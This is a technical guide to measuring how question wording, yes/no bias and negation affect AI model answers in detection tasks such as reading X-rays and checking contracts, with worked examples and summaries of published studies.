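| Wording | When to use it |
|---|---|
| "Not found in the 42 pages supplied" | The search is complete, but the remaining risk is unknown or above the rule-out standard |
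| "Probably absent (4% risk)" | The probability is well calibrated but above the rule-out standard |
| "Ruled out (risk below 1%)" | The risk is below a standard that the reader can see |
| "Not confirmed" | The question was whether the evidence is strong enough for a "yes" |
| "Could not check" | The file is unreadable or the relevant part is missing |

Readers can easily mistake "not found" for "not there", so the answer should mention any gap in the search. For one of these contracts, it might read, "I found no cancellation clause in the 42 pages supplied, but two schedules are missing and could contain one. This contract should go to a lawyer."

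## Testing whether the answer survives turning the question round

Choosing a standard of proof does little good if the model's answer depends on the question's wording. The basic check is to ask about the same case twice, once whether something is present and once whether it is absent, and see whether the answers are consistent. One such pair can show that a model is inconsistent, but finding out why takes several more versions of the question.

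### Separating the judgment from the bias

Suppose a tester shows a model the same X-ray many times, asking "Is a fracture present?" half the time and "Is a fracture absent?" the other half. A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second both mean that the model judges a fracture to be present. The model gives that verdict 70% of the time with the first wording and 90% with the second.

Huang turns such shares into two numbers. Let $p_+$ be the share of "present" verdicts when "yes" means present, and $p_-$ the share when "no" means present. Then

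$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 = 0.7 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.6$$

$$b = p_+ - p_- = 0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$$

The judgment, $z$, runs from −1 (always "absent") to +1 (always "present"). A tendency to answer "yes" raises $p_+$ and lowers $p_-$, so it largely cancels out of their sum. The bias, $b$, is positive when the model tends toward "yes" and negative when it tends toward "no". Here the model answers "no" 30% of the time to one question and 90% of the time to the other, or 60% overall. A consistent model would answer "no" exactly half the time, whatever its judgment of the X-ray.

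Suppose the model behaves this way on every fractured bone. On healthy bones, it wrongly concludes that a fracture is present 10% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second, so $b$ is again −0.2. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, the errors are as follows.

| Question | Fractures missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
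| "Is a fracture present?" | 15 | 95 | 245 | 1,595 |
| "Is a fracture absent?" | 5 | 285 | 335 | 785 |

Because of the pull toward "no", the first wording leads to three times as many missed fractures as the second, but a third as many false alarms. Changing one word has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. The two wordings do equal harm if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The first does less harm if a miss is 10 times as bad, and the second does less if it is 100 times as bad. However, the wording is an unreliable way to control the trade-off, because the pull may change with the next version of the model.

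A model can contradict itself and still have a $b$ of zero, because $b$ is the share of pairs in which the model answers "yes" twice minus the share in which it answers "no" twice. If each share is 15%, $b$ is zero but the model contradicts itself on 30% of the pairs. A tester should report the total share of contradictory pairs as well as $b$.

### Running the test

1. Write mirrored pairs. Huang's pairs differ in a single word: "Do you APPROVE" a certain action, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. The equivalent for X-rays is "present" and "absent". Any one pair may have its own quirks, so write several. Huang used 12 for each dilemma.

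2. Swap the printed order of the options. Half the prompts should end with "Answer yes or no" and half with "Answer no or yes". Suppose $b$ is −0.2 when "yes" comes first and zero when "no" comes first. The average of the two, −0.1, is the pull toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, also −0.1, is the pull toward whichever option comes last.

3. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, as in "Is a fracture present? Answer A for yes or B for no." Then swap the letters, the printed order and the wording of the question, which makes eight versions in all. If the model still affirms what the question proposes more than half of the time, the letters and their order can't be the reason. What remains is verdict attachment. An ordinary yes/no test can miss it, because a pull toward affirming and a pull toward the word "no" may cancel out.

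4. Repeat every version in a fresh session, so that the model can't see its earlier answers and match them. Use the settings that the finished system will use. If 100 cases each get one answer per wording, chance alone can move the $b$ in the example by about 0.1 in either direction. Cutting that to 0.05 could take more than 400 cases.

5. Score the results separately for cases with and without the danger, since the same pull causes different errors in each. Count refusals and non-committal replies separately too, as *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) does in a study that flips questions about both factual and contested statements.

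The four yes/no versions and eight lettered ones make 12 prompts per case. With three repeats and 200 cases, that is 7,200 calls to the model for each pair of wordings.

When the budget is tight, it is better to cut repeats than wordings. Huang also asked models to rate actions on numerical scales, and measured what made a model's ratings of the same action vary. In the typical configuration, about 10% of the variation was random differences between repeats, and the rest came from changes in the form of the question. Extra repeats also don't make up for a small number of cases. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but the main results cover only 18 dilemmas, so the margins of error are still wide.

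### Two models with opposite problems

Those answers came from ten models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, which Huang ran in the summer of 2026. With different reasoning settings, they made 23 configurations. The dilemmas concerned subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. (There were 20 at first, but some models refused to answer two about veterinary medicine.)

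Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had the largest yes/no bias. Its $b$ was −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias toward the option printed last accounted for −0.21. Its verdict attachment was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who asked only whether the model approved would have wrongly concluded that it objected to nearly everything. The exact figures are uncertain because only 43% of the planned question sets had readable answers to every question.

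OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed to have almost no bias, with a $b$ of −0.08, which could be chance. But when Huang replaced the words with letters, the model affirmed what the question proposed about 71% of the time, a verdict attachment of +0.42. Results were similar with the digits 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

In a detection task, a bias like Luna's would have the opposite effect to a pull toward "no", causing false alarms when the question is "Is a fracture present?" and false reassurance when it is "Is a fracture absent?" A team could introduce this bias by accident when switching the answers from words to letters, which programmers often do because letters are easier for software to read. A model that was balanced with "yes" and "no" may not be balanced with "A" and "B".

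The +0.42 also depends on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so each version asked about a different course of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, which could be chance, while its ordinary yes/no bias grew to −0.35. Luna had passed the simpler test but failed this one. Tests would therefore benefit from both kinds of pair, such as "present" and "absent" for a word swap, and "Does this X-ray show a fracture?" and "Is this X-ray free of fractures?" for a full rewrite.

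Reasoning helps, but unevenly. It brought Sonnet 4.5's $b$ about 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the pull toward the last option from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no clear effect on the pull toward a particular word. Testers should record how much reasoning the model actually did, because the name of a setting can be misleading. On "low" effort, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of calls.

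### From moral dilemmas to factual questions

There is good reason to expect smaller biases on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a fracture is present, than on questions people disagree about, such as assisted dying. Huang found that wording mattered most when a model had no clear preference between the options, and hardly at all when it strongly favoured one.

Suppose one wording halves the odds of the verdict "present" and the other doubles them. If the model is evenly split, the odds become 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so it reaches that verdict 33% of the time under one wording and 67% under the other. If it is nearly certain, with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "present", they become 25 to 1 and 100 to 1, so it reaches that verdict 96% and 99% of the time. The wording changes the odds by the same factors in both cases, but $b$ is −0.33 in the first and −0.03 in the second.

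Most X-rays are probably easy, so the average bias on X-rays should be smaller than on dilemmas. But a test made up of easy X-rays would miss the bias on hard ones. The same problem affects Huang's findings of little bias. Gemini 3 Flash showed little bias, but it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning also showed little bias, and it was close to undecided on 17, so its result is much better evidence of robustness.

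Studies of questions with right answers show the same problem outside ethics. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly toward "yes" on logic questions and others strongly toward "no", including current models that reason before answering. Because average accuracy can hide this imbalance, the paper scores models on the lower of two figures: their accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and their accuracy on those whose answer is "no". A model that is right on 55% of the first kind and 99% of the second averages 77% but scores 55%.

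*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine and finance. One asks whether a person who wants to sue a retail chain has "a courts question", and its counterpart is "This is not a courts question, correct?" The models did well on average but answered every version correctly in hardly any cases. This is a severe test, because each case had about 63 yes/no versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases. Some versions also added a misleading premise, and a model can fail others by misreading the "not". The result shows that average accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency, but it doesn't measure the size of the pull toward "yes" or "no".

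### Legal texts and a disputed lean toward "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* is the study closest to checking contracts. Braun tested five older models on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Acquiescence bias is the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. Braun first asked a neutral question that named both options, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", and then asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

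In English, asking the plain yes/no question instead of the neutral version raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The "agree" question had a similar effect. With the "disagree" question, four of the five models again answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

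The published counts don't fully support this conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid, which is the first option. A fair comparison therefore sets how often the model answered "no" to this question against how often it chose the first option in the neutral version. The table makes that comparison for the English texts and treats "agree" and "disagree" as a mirrored pair.

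| Model | First option, neutral question | First option, "agree" ("yes") | First option, "disagree" ("no") | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four of the models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o leaned neither way. Both questions moved every model away from the first option, which a bias toward one word can't explain. Printed order may have contributed, since the neutral question listed the first option first, which could have inflated its share. The other prompts always put "Yes" before "No". Braun used only one prompt of each type, so the data can't separate these explanations.

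Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Across the same five models, $b$ ranges from −0.15 to +0.34 in German and from +0.07 to +0.62 in Polish.

When Braun replaced the neutral question with a yes/no question in English, GPT-4o's false negatives rose by 29% and its true negatives by 48%. Gemma's false negatives more than quadrupled. A law firm that switched from "Is this clause valid or void?" to "Is this clause valid?" could therefore change its error rates without changing the model.

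### Patients asking about the same trials

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions that patients might ask, in positive and negative versions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Both versions came with the same summaries of clinical trials. The models replied in a short paragraph, and a separate model classified the effect described in each reply as an increase in the outcome, a decrease, no difference or uncertain.

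Yun and colleagues also had the models answer the positive question twice, to measure how often replies differ by chance. Those pairs agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for pairs with one positive and one negative question. The change of wording therefore caused about one extra mismatch in every 24 pairs. Without the repeated question as a baseline, the full 28% mismatch rate would have looked like an effect of wording.

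The gap was 3.0 percentage points for single questions and 7.7 points (78.4% versus 70.7%) for conversations of several turns. The longer conversations changed more than the wording. In one version, the patient mentions a friend's success and finally says, "I'll proceed with X as you recommended." In the other, the friend had no success and the patient decides to avoid the treatment, so social pressure probably explains part of the larger gap.

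Many of the single questions were not exact opposites either. Some studies can show that a treatment helps a condition while others show that it harms, so a model could correctly answer "yes" to both questions. This matters less than it would if the test compared only the words "yes" and "no", because Yun and colleagues compared how the replies described the evidence. But a question about harm may lead a model to discuss a different outcome. The agreement rates also don't show which way the answers moved, so a hospital can't use them to determine whether negative questions cause more false reassurance or more false alarms.

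### The same pull in six languages

The largest multilingual test is the October 2026 study in which Huang and colleagues collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. It was again about morality, using up to 105 short stories per language and questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?"

Every model leaned toward "no" in every language when the question was plain. The study reports an average lean of −0.11, which is half the difference between the two wordings. This section uses the full difference, −0.22, which is almost the same as in the X-ray example. The size of the lean depended heavily on the combination of model and language, so an English test can't replace a Japanese one.

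The models were still biased when offered lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". They slightly preferred whichever statement came second, by 0.10 on the same scale, and preferred the statement that repeated the key word of the question by 0.16. Swapping the order of the statements corrects only for the first preference, so the test also needs both wordings of the question.

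Testers should leave negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" out of the mirrored pairs and test negation separately. The opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain ones.

Recent models leaned toward "no" on moral stories in six languages, older ones mostly leaned toward "yes" in Braun's English pairs, and models leaned in both directions on logic. We can't tell from these results which way a model will lean on X-rays or contracts, so the tester has to measure the bias for each model, task and language.

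### Getting a usable answer from a biased model

The simplest remedy is to ask both questions in a mirrored pair every time and combine the answers. This works even if nobody knows whether the word or the verdict caused the bias, because either one pushes the two answers in opposite directions. It doubles the number of questions and requires a rule for conflicting answers.

In the X-ray example, suppose the hospital accepts the model's verdict when the two answers agree and sends the patient to a radiologist when they don't. If the two answers are independent, about 340 of the 1,000 patients go to the radiologist. Among the rest, the model misses about two fractures and raises about 29 false alarms. In practice, the model will often misjudge the same difficult X-rays under both wordings. In the worst case, only 200 patients go to the radiologist, and the model misses 5 fractures and raises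 95 false alarms. That is still fewer errors than either question alone would produce, but a radiologist has to read 200 extra X-rays.

Asking for a rating avoids the words "yes" and "no". The tester asks how likely a fracture is to be present, from 0 to 100, and in another session how likely it is to be absent. The two numbers should add up to 100. If they are 70 and 40, the model is inconsistent by 10 points. The second answer implies a 60% chance of a fracture, so a reasonable combined estimate is 65%, the average of 70 and 60.

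Huang's ratings were much steadier than the yes/no answers. Across different versions of the rating question, the typical spread was between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, whereas reversing a yes/no question could produce a bias of 0.9. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is large. The wording of the question and the direction of the scale caused most of the remaining variation. Choosing 0–10 or 0–100 made little difference, so there is no need to test both. Steady ratings can still be wrong, and checking whether they are well calibrated requires comparing them with known cases.

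A third remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the verdict. When Huang tried this, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear decision. Two different recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored and never recorded opposite decisions. Nearly all the difficulty was in deciding whether a reply contained a decision at all. For X-rays, the second model needs a category for replies such as "possible hairline fracture, suggest follow-up", and a person should review those cases.

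Free text removes the bias toward a particular answer word, but the question can still influence the reply. In the study by Yun and colleagues, models answered in free text and a second model recorded the result, yet the question's wording still affected the results. Free text can also lose information about uncertainty. In the multilingual study, a model's free-text sentences about a story all agreed 81% of the time, compared with 49% for lettered choices. A hospital that refers patients at a 3% risk needs to distinguish 2% from 10%, but "there is probably no fracture" could describe either risk.

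For most detection systems, it is therefore best to start by asking for a rating under both wordings and using free-text answers to check a sample of cases. If the software can accept only "yes" or "no", the fallback is to ask the mirrored pair of yes/no questions.

The team should rerun the test whenever the model, prompt or answer format changes, and occasionally when nothing has changed. Huang resent some prompts unchanged days or weeks later. Sonnet 4.5 changed about 1% of its answers and Luna about 14%, although Luna's average judgment hardly moved. A team that compared only a few of Luna's answers before and after an update could easily mistake this ordinary variation for a change in the model.

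## Testing whether the model reads "no" and "not" correctly

A model that ignores the negation in a question gives the opposite of the right answer. If it reads "Is the X-ray free of fractures?" as asking whether there are fractures, it will answer "yes" for a broken bone, which is false reassurance, and "no" for a healthy one, which is a false alarm. The better the model is at spotting fractures, the more often it will be wrong. Answer-word bias, by contrast, makes one of these errors more common and the other rarer.

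Two other failures look similar but need their own tests. A model choosing from a list may favor "no fracture" even when a fracture is visible. A model checking a document may not notice that something is missing, such as an allergy that belongs in a patient's notes.

### Ignoring the negation

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly. For example, a model that had named Madrid as the capital of Spain then had to answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Two 2026 models still did so often, Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

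Yoon and colleagues traced the process inside four open models. The word "not" weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens those that promote city names in general, and boosts a stock alternative such as "Paris". If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, the model outputs "Madrid" anyway. Models therefore repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also repeated it more often when it was their stock alternative.

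This failure gets worse as the model becomes surer, unlike answer-word bias, which matters most when the model is undecided. A test for this failure therefore needs obvious cases as well as difficult ones. The pattern may be weaker for yes/no questions, since the questions studied mostly ask for a name. Yoon and colleagues reduced the failures with a training method that requires a larger change in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer.

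*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open models contain components that process negation correctly even when the final answer is wrong. In the last layers, attention (the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words) promotes simple shortcuts that override the correct result. Disabling that part of the attention greatly improved accuracy. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model can't understand the sentence, and a different wording may produce the right answer.

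Models can score much lower when a question says "not correct" instead of "incorrect". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, 29 models averaged 52.3% on logic questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 33.6% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

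Guessing would score about 50%, so Sonnet must usually have taken the question the other way. That reading is reasonable because English speakers often use such questions to invite agreement. The testers also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. I take the result more as a reason to avoid the wording than as evidence that the models can't handle negation.

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) presented moral proposals to 16 models, wording each as both "They should" do something and "They should not". They counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. By that measure, support among four small open models rose from 24% to 77% when the proposal was negated.

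The models disagreed with 76% of the positive proposals and 77% of the negative ones, so the word "not" made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. They may have ignored it, or they may have leaned toward "disagree" whatever the proposal. These totals fit either explanation. A model could also reject both proposals without contradicting itself if it considered the action optional, but human coders found that view in only 1 of 198 answers. Most of the commercial models were more stable.

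### Why CLIP confuses "a dog" with "no dog"

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, matches pictures with text. It turns each picture and each caption into a point in the same mathematical space, and training moves matching pairs closer together. To describe a new picture, a program picks the caption whose point is nearest. Captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so CLIP learns far more from the word "dog" than from the word "no". As a result, the captions "a dog" and "no dog" end up close to each other and to pictures of dogs.

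Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, using a benchmark called NegBench. On one set of photos, CLIP had to choose the right description from four. It did so 82% of the time when the right description named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent.

CLIP scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was making a systematic error. Suppose a photo shows a dog, and the right description is "This image does not include a cat". A model that ignores "not" will prefer "This image does not include a dog", because that sentence mentions the dog.

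Larger versions of CLIP did no better. On chest X-rays, two medical models of the same type, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, scored 15.8% and 33.2% lower when choosing between a finding and its negation than when choosing between two different findings.

Alhamoud and colleagues then gave CLIP and a variant called NegCLIP extra training. The table shows how often each model chose the right description out of four options.

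| Extra training | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary captions | 34.7% | 28.9% |
| Captions that also mention absent objects | 47.3% | 40.4% |
| The same captions plus multiple-choice practice | 54.4% | 56.2% |

Ordinary captions didn't help, so the gains came from the negation examples, not just from more training. The last row probably overstates how much the models learned about negation, because the practice questions had the same four-option format as the test. Even with that practice, both models were wrong more than 40% of the time.

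A hospital that searches its X-ray archive with a model like this should avoid queries such as "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung). It could instead search for "pneumothorax" and take the images that match least, using a cut-off checked on known cases.

*NegVQA* (2025) found that 20 vision-language models also had trouble with negated questions. These models take in images and text and write an answer instead of picking the nearest caption, so they need not have had the same flaw. Performance first fell and then rose as the models got larger.

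### Choosing "No pneumothorax" when there is one

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that write answers about chest X-rays tend to choose negated options. Each of the 235 questions in the main test asks which finding is present. The three options are a finding that the X-ray shows, such as "Pneumothorax"; its negation, "No pneumothorax"; and a different finding.

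MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, answered 31.49% correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from Alibaba, answered 30.21% correctly. Each chose "No X" for a visible X in 153 of the 235 cases, which accounts for nearly all their errors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made this error in 25 cases, and LLaVA-Med, a medical model, never did. On a larger set of 135,754 questions, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL again chose "No X" more than 62% of the time.

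The count of "No X" answers is more reliable than the accuracy figures because "No X" is false every time. The paper doesn't make clear whether the third finding could also be present, in which case a true answer would count as wrong in the accuracy figures.

Fang and colleagues explain the error by splitting each option's score into support for the finding and preference for the wording. In their example, the finding gets 5.0 points, the positive wording adds 0.3 and the negative wording adds 1.2. The model therefore picks the right finding but gets its polarity wrong, because "No X" scores 6.2, "X" scores 5.3 and the third option scores 3.8.

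Poor image recognition could produce the same answers. A model that detects neither the pneumothorax nor the third finding might choose "No pneumothorax" because it is the only option that fits what the model detected. The finding that the negative option denies is present in every case, so the test can't show whether a model chose that option for its negative wording or because it missed the finding.

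A control experiment by Fang and colleagues helps a little. For 210 of the questions, they offered three positively worded findings instead, and only one was present.

| Model | Correct with "No X" as an option | Correct with only positive options |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 30.00% | 56.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.00% | 46.19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 50.95% | 60.95% |
| GPT-4o | 62.38% | 45.71% |

Three models improved, which suggests that the negated option was causing some of their errors. But they still got 39% to 54% of the questions wrong, so they also often failed to identify the finding. GPT-4o did worse. In the main test, the right answer is always the finding that also appears with "No" in front of it, and GPT-4o may have used that clue.

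Changing the wording of the negated option also changed the results, even though the X-rays stayed the same. MedGemma-4B chose that option 124 times when it was worded "X is not present", 153 times for "No X", 178 for "Absence of X", 214 for "Clear of X" and 215 for "No evidence of X". Poor vision alone can't explain that spread. Qwen2.5-VL differed, choosing the option 188 times for "X is not present", 168 for "No evidence of X" and 132 for "Clear of X". A team can't assume that wording safe with one model will be safe with another.

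Step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of "No X" answers from 153 to 122 for MedGemma-4B and to 57 for Qwen2.5-VL. Showing the models three worked examples made almost no difference.

Reasoning sometimes increased errors when the question asked which finding was absent. For these questions, the benchmark expects "Edema" and counts "No edema" as an error. With reasoning, LLaVA-Med's errors rose from 42 to 446 out of 507. MedGemma-4B's errors fell from 351 to 282 on the same questions but rose from 79 to 177 out of 359 on another set. These errors matter much less, because "No edema" is a natural and true reply to such a question.

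### What the rule-based repair shows

Fang and colleagues also wrote a rule that corrects answers after the model has given them. It acts only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Exactly one option is negated.
2. The model chose that option.
3. The question clearly asks about presence or clearly asks about absence.
4. Exactly one positive option can replace the chosen one without ambiguity.

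The rule then replaces "No X" with "X". It raised MedGemma-4B from 31.49% to 96.60% and Qwen2.5-VL from 30.21% to 95.32%.

These gains don't show that the system got better at reading X-rays. The rule never uses the image, and in this test "No X" is never the right answer, so every replacement is correct. A program could score 100% without a model by picking the finding that also appears in negated form.

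The repaired score can even reward a worse model, as the last row of this table shows with an invented program.

| System | Times it chose the negated option | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 62.55% | 73.19% |
| MedGemma-4B | 153 | 31.49% | 96.60% |
| MedGemma-4B, with "No evidence of X" | 215 | 7.66% | 99.15% |
| A program that always picks "No X" | 235 | 0% | 100% |

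The rule would be dangerous if a hospital asked the same question about every patient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and the third option is never present. A perfect model would choose "No pneumothorax" for the other 950. The rule would change those answers to "Pneumothorax", causing 950 false alarms.

On about 30,000 questions from a general chest X-ray benchmark, the rule changed only 51 answers. It corrected 28 and spoiled one, and accuracy rose from 80.36% to 80.45%. (The paper warns that the gains are not proof of clinical readiness.)

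The rule makes more sense as a way to flag answers that don't fit the question. "No pneumothorax" doesn't answer "Which finding is present?", so software can flag it and then ask about pneumothorax separately or send the X-ray to a radiologist. The software needs a list of negative phrases to recognize these answers. The original rule missed every reworded option in the presence test, and a longer list fixed that.

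Fang and colleagues also trained both models on 4,000 questions in the same format, and both then scored 100%. But the models could have learned simply to avoid options that begin with "No" when the question asks what is present. A fair test of either remedy would include X-rays for which "No X" is the right answer.

### Noticing that something is missing

Models can also fail to notice an absence when no negative word is involved. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program can do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on changes to computer code. The three models tested on finding added lines did much better, each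 scoring at least 86%.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is how attention works. A model can attend to an added line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause. The markers aren't a practical remedy, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

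Those models are now old, but an August 2026 study of medical notes found a similar weakness. When software drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, a second model often checks them against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often the checking model gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight designs, it did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

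New wording, voting among several answers and automatic prompt improvement changed how many notes the checker flagged overall, but it still couldn't usefully separate incomplete notes from complete ones.

Changing the task worked better. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note, so it answers questions such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" instead of "Is anything missing?" The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Another version caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

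Even the best version is too weak to rule out an omission. If 30% of notes lack an important fact, a clean result lowers the risk of an omission only to about 22%, so the checker should report "not found" rather than "ruled out".

### A short test set

To test for ignored negation, a builder could collect 100 X-rays with a clear fracture and 100 without one. For each X-ray, the model says whether each of these statements is true, in a fresh session each time:

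- "A fracture is present."
- "A fracture is absent."
- "There is no evidence of a fracture."
- "The bone is clear of fractures."

This takes 800 calls. The X-rays should be clear enough for experts to agree on, because a poor image could show no evidence of a fracture that is really there. The pattern of answers helps to identify the problem:

| Model | "Present", fracture | "Present", no fracture | Negative statement, fracture | Negative statement, no fracture |
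|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and sees correctly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ignores the negation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Always answers "no" | No | No | No | No |
| Never sees a fracture | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Real models will show a mixture of these patterns. The three negative statements need separate scores because a model may handle "absent" well and "clear of" badly.

Next, the builder should ask the model to choose between "A fracture is present" and one of the negative versions, shown in random order. Suppose the model accepts "A fracture is absent" for 5 of the 100 broken bones when it sees that statement alone, but chooses it for 20 when it sees both options. The 15 extra errors suggest that the model favors the negated option when it has to choose.

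Because half of the X-rays show no fracture, a program that always picks the negated option would score 50%. Trying to repair a perfect model's answers by changing every "absent" to "present" would lower its score from 100% to 50%. Running the test without the images is also worthwhile, because a score well above 50% would mean that the wording gives away the answers.

If the system also checks documents, the builder can delete one important fact from each of 100 complete notes and mix the edited copies with the originals. Making sure the fact is really gone takes care. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to completely remove a fact failed verification.

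## Finding which error a model prefers when no costs are stated

A model that recommends action only when danger is very likely can send too many sick people home, even if it reads every "not" correctly and answers mirrored pairs consistently. Users rarely say how bad each error would be, but the model still has to recommend something. Its recommendations therefore imply a cost ratio, called the default trade-off, even if its developer never considered one. A team can estimate that ratio from the model's answers alone.

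### Recovering the ratio from a model's answers

Suppose a model gives one patient a 20% chance of needing emergency care and advises against going to hospital. It gives another patient a 30% chance and advises going. If it uses a single threshold for both, that threshold lies between 20% and 30%, so the model treats a false reassurance as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Economists would call this a revealed preference, because it is inferred from the model's choices, whether or not the model calculated any costs.

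Yamin and colleagues used this idea to study emergency triage. Their method has four steps.

1. Ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care now, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a separate session, describe the same patient and ask whether they should go to the emergency room now, yes or no.
3. Repeat this for many patients and fit a curve for how often the model refers patients at each stated probability $p$. The usual choice is a logistic curve, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that fit best:

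$$P(\text{refer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bp)}}$$

4. Find the probability at which the model refers half of the patients, $p^{*} = -a/b$, and convert it to a cost ratio, $k = (1-p^{*})/p^{*}$.

Here is an invented example with 600 patients, 100 at each stated probability.

| Stated probability of an emergency | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred, out of 100 | 2 | 5 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 100 |

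The best fit is about $a = -5$ and $b = 20$, so the model switches at 25% and its cost ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The rule "refer above 25%" reproduces 534 of the 600 decisions, or 89%. Yamin and colleagues found that rules of this kind generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. A much lower figure would mean that something other than the stated probability was driving the decisions, so no single ratio would describe the model well.

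The first step should be to ask how likely the danger is, which is different from how confident the model is in its advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases and found that 96% of their confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed.

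At low thresholds, a small error in the estimate changes the ratio a lot. Moving from 5% to 3%, for example, raises it from 19 to 32. The test therefore needs many cases near the switching point. If the model refers everybody and its lowest stated probability is 5%, the tester learns only that the ratio is at least 19.

The recovered ratio also depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose that only 10% of the patients to whom the model gives a 25% risk need emergency care. The model's ratio is 3 by its own estimates, but it is referring patients at a true risk of 10%, which makes the actual ratio 9. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated, so a hospital needs cases with known outcomes to work out the actual ratio.

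Answer-word bias can distort the result too. Yamin and colleagues always used "yes" to mean that the patient should go, so a bias toward the word "no" looks the same as a reluctance to refer. A tester could also ask "Should I stay away from the emergency room for now?" and compare the two switching points. If they are 25% and 15%, the implied ratios are 3 and 5.7, and the gap comes from the wording.

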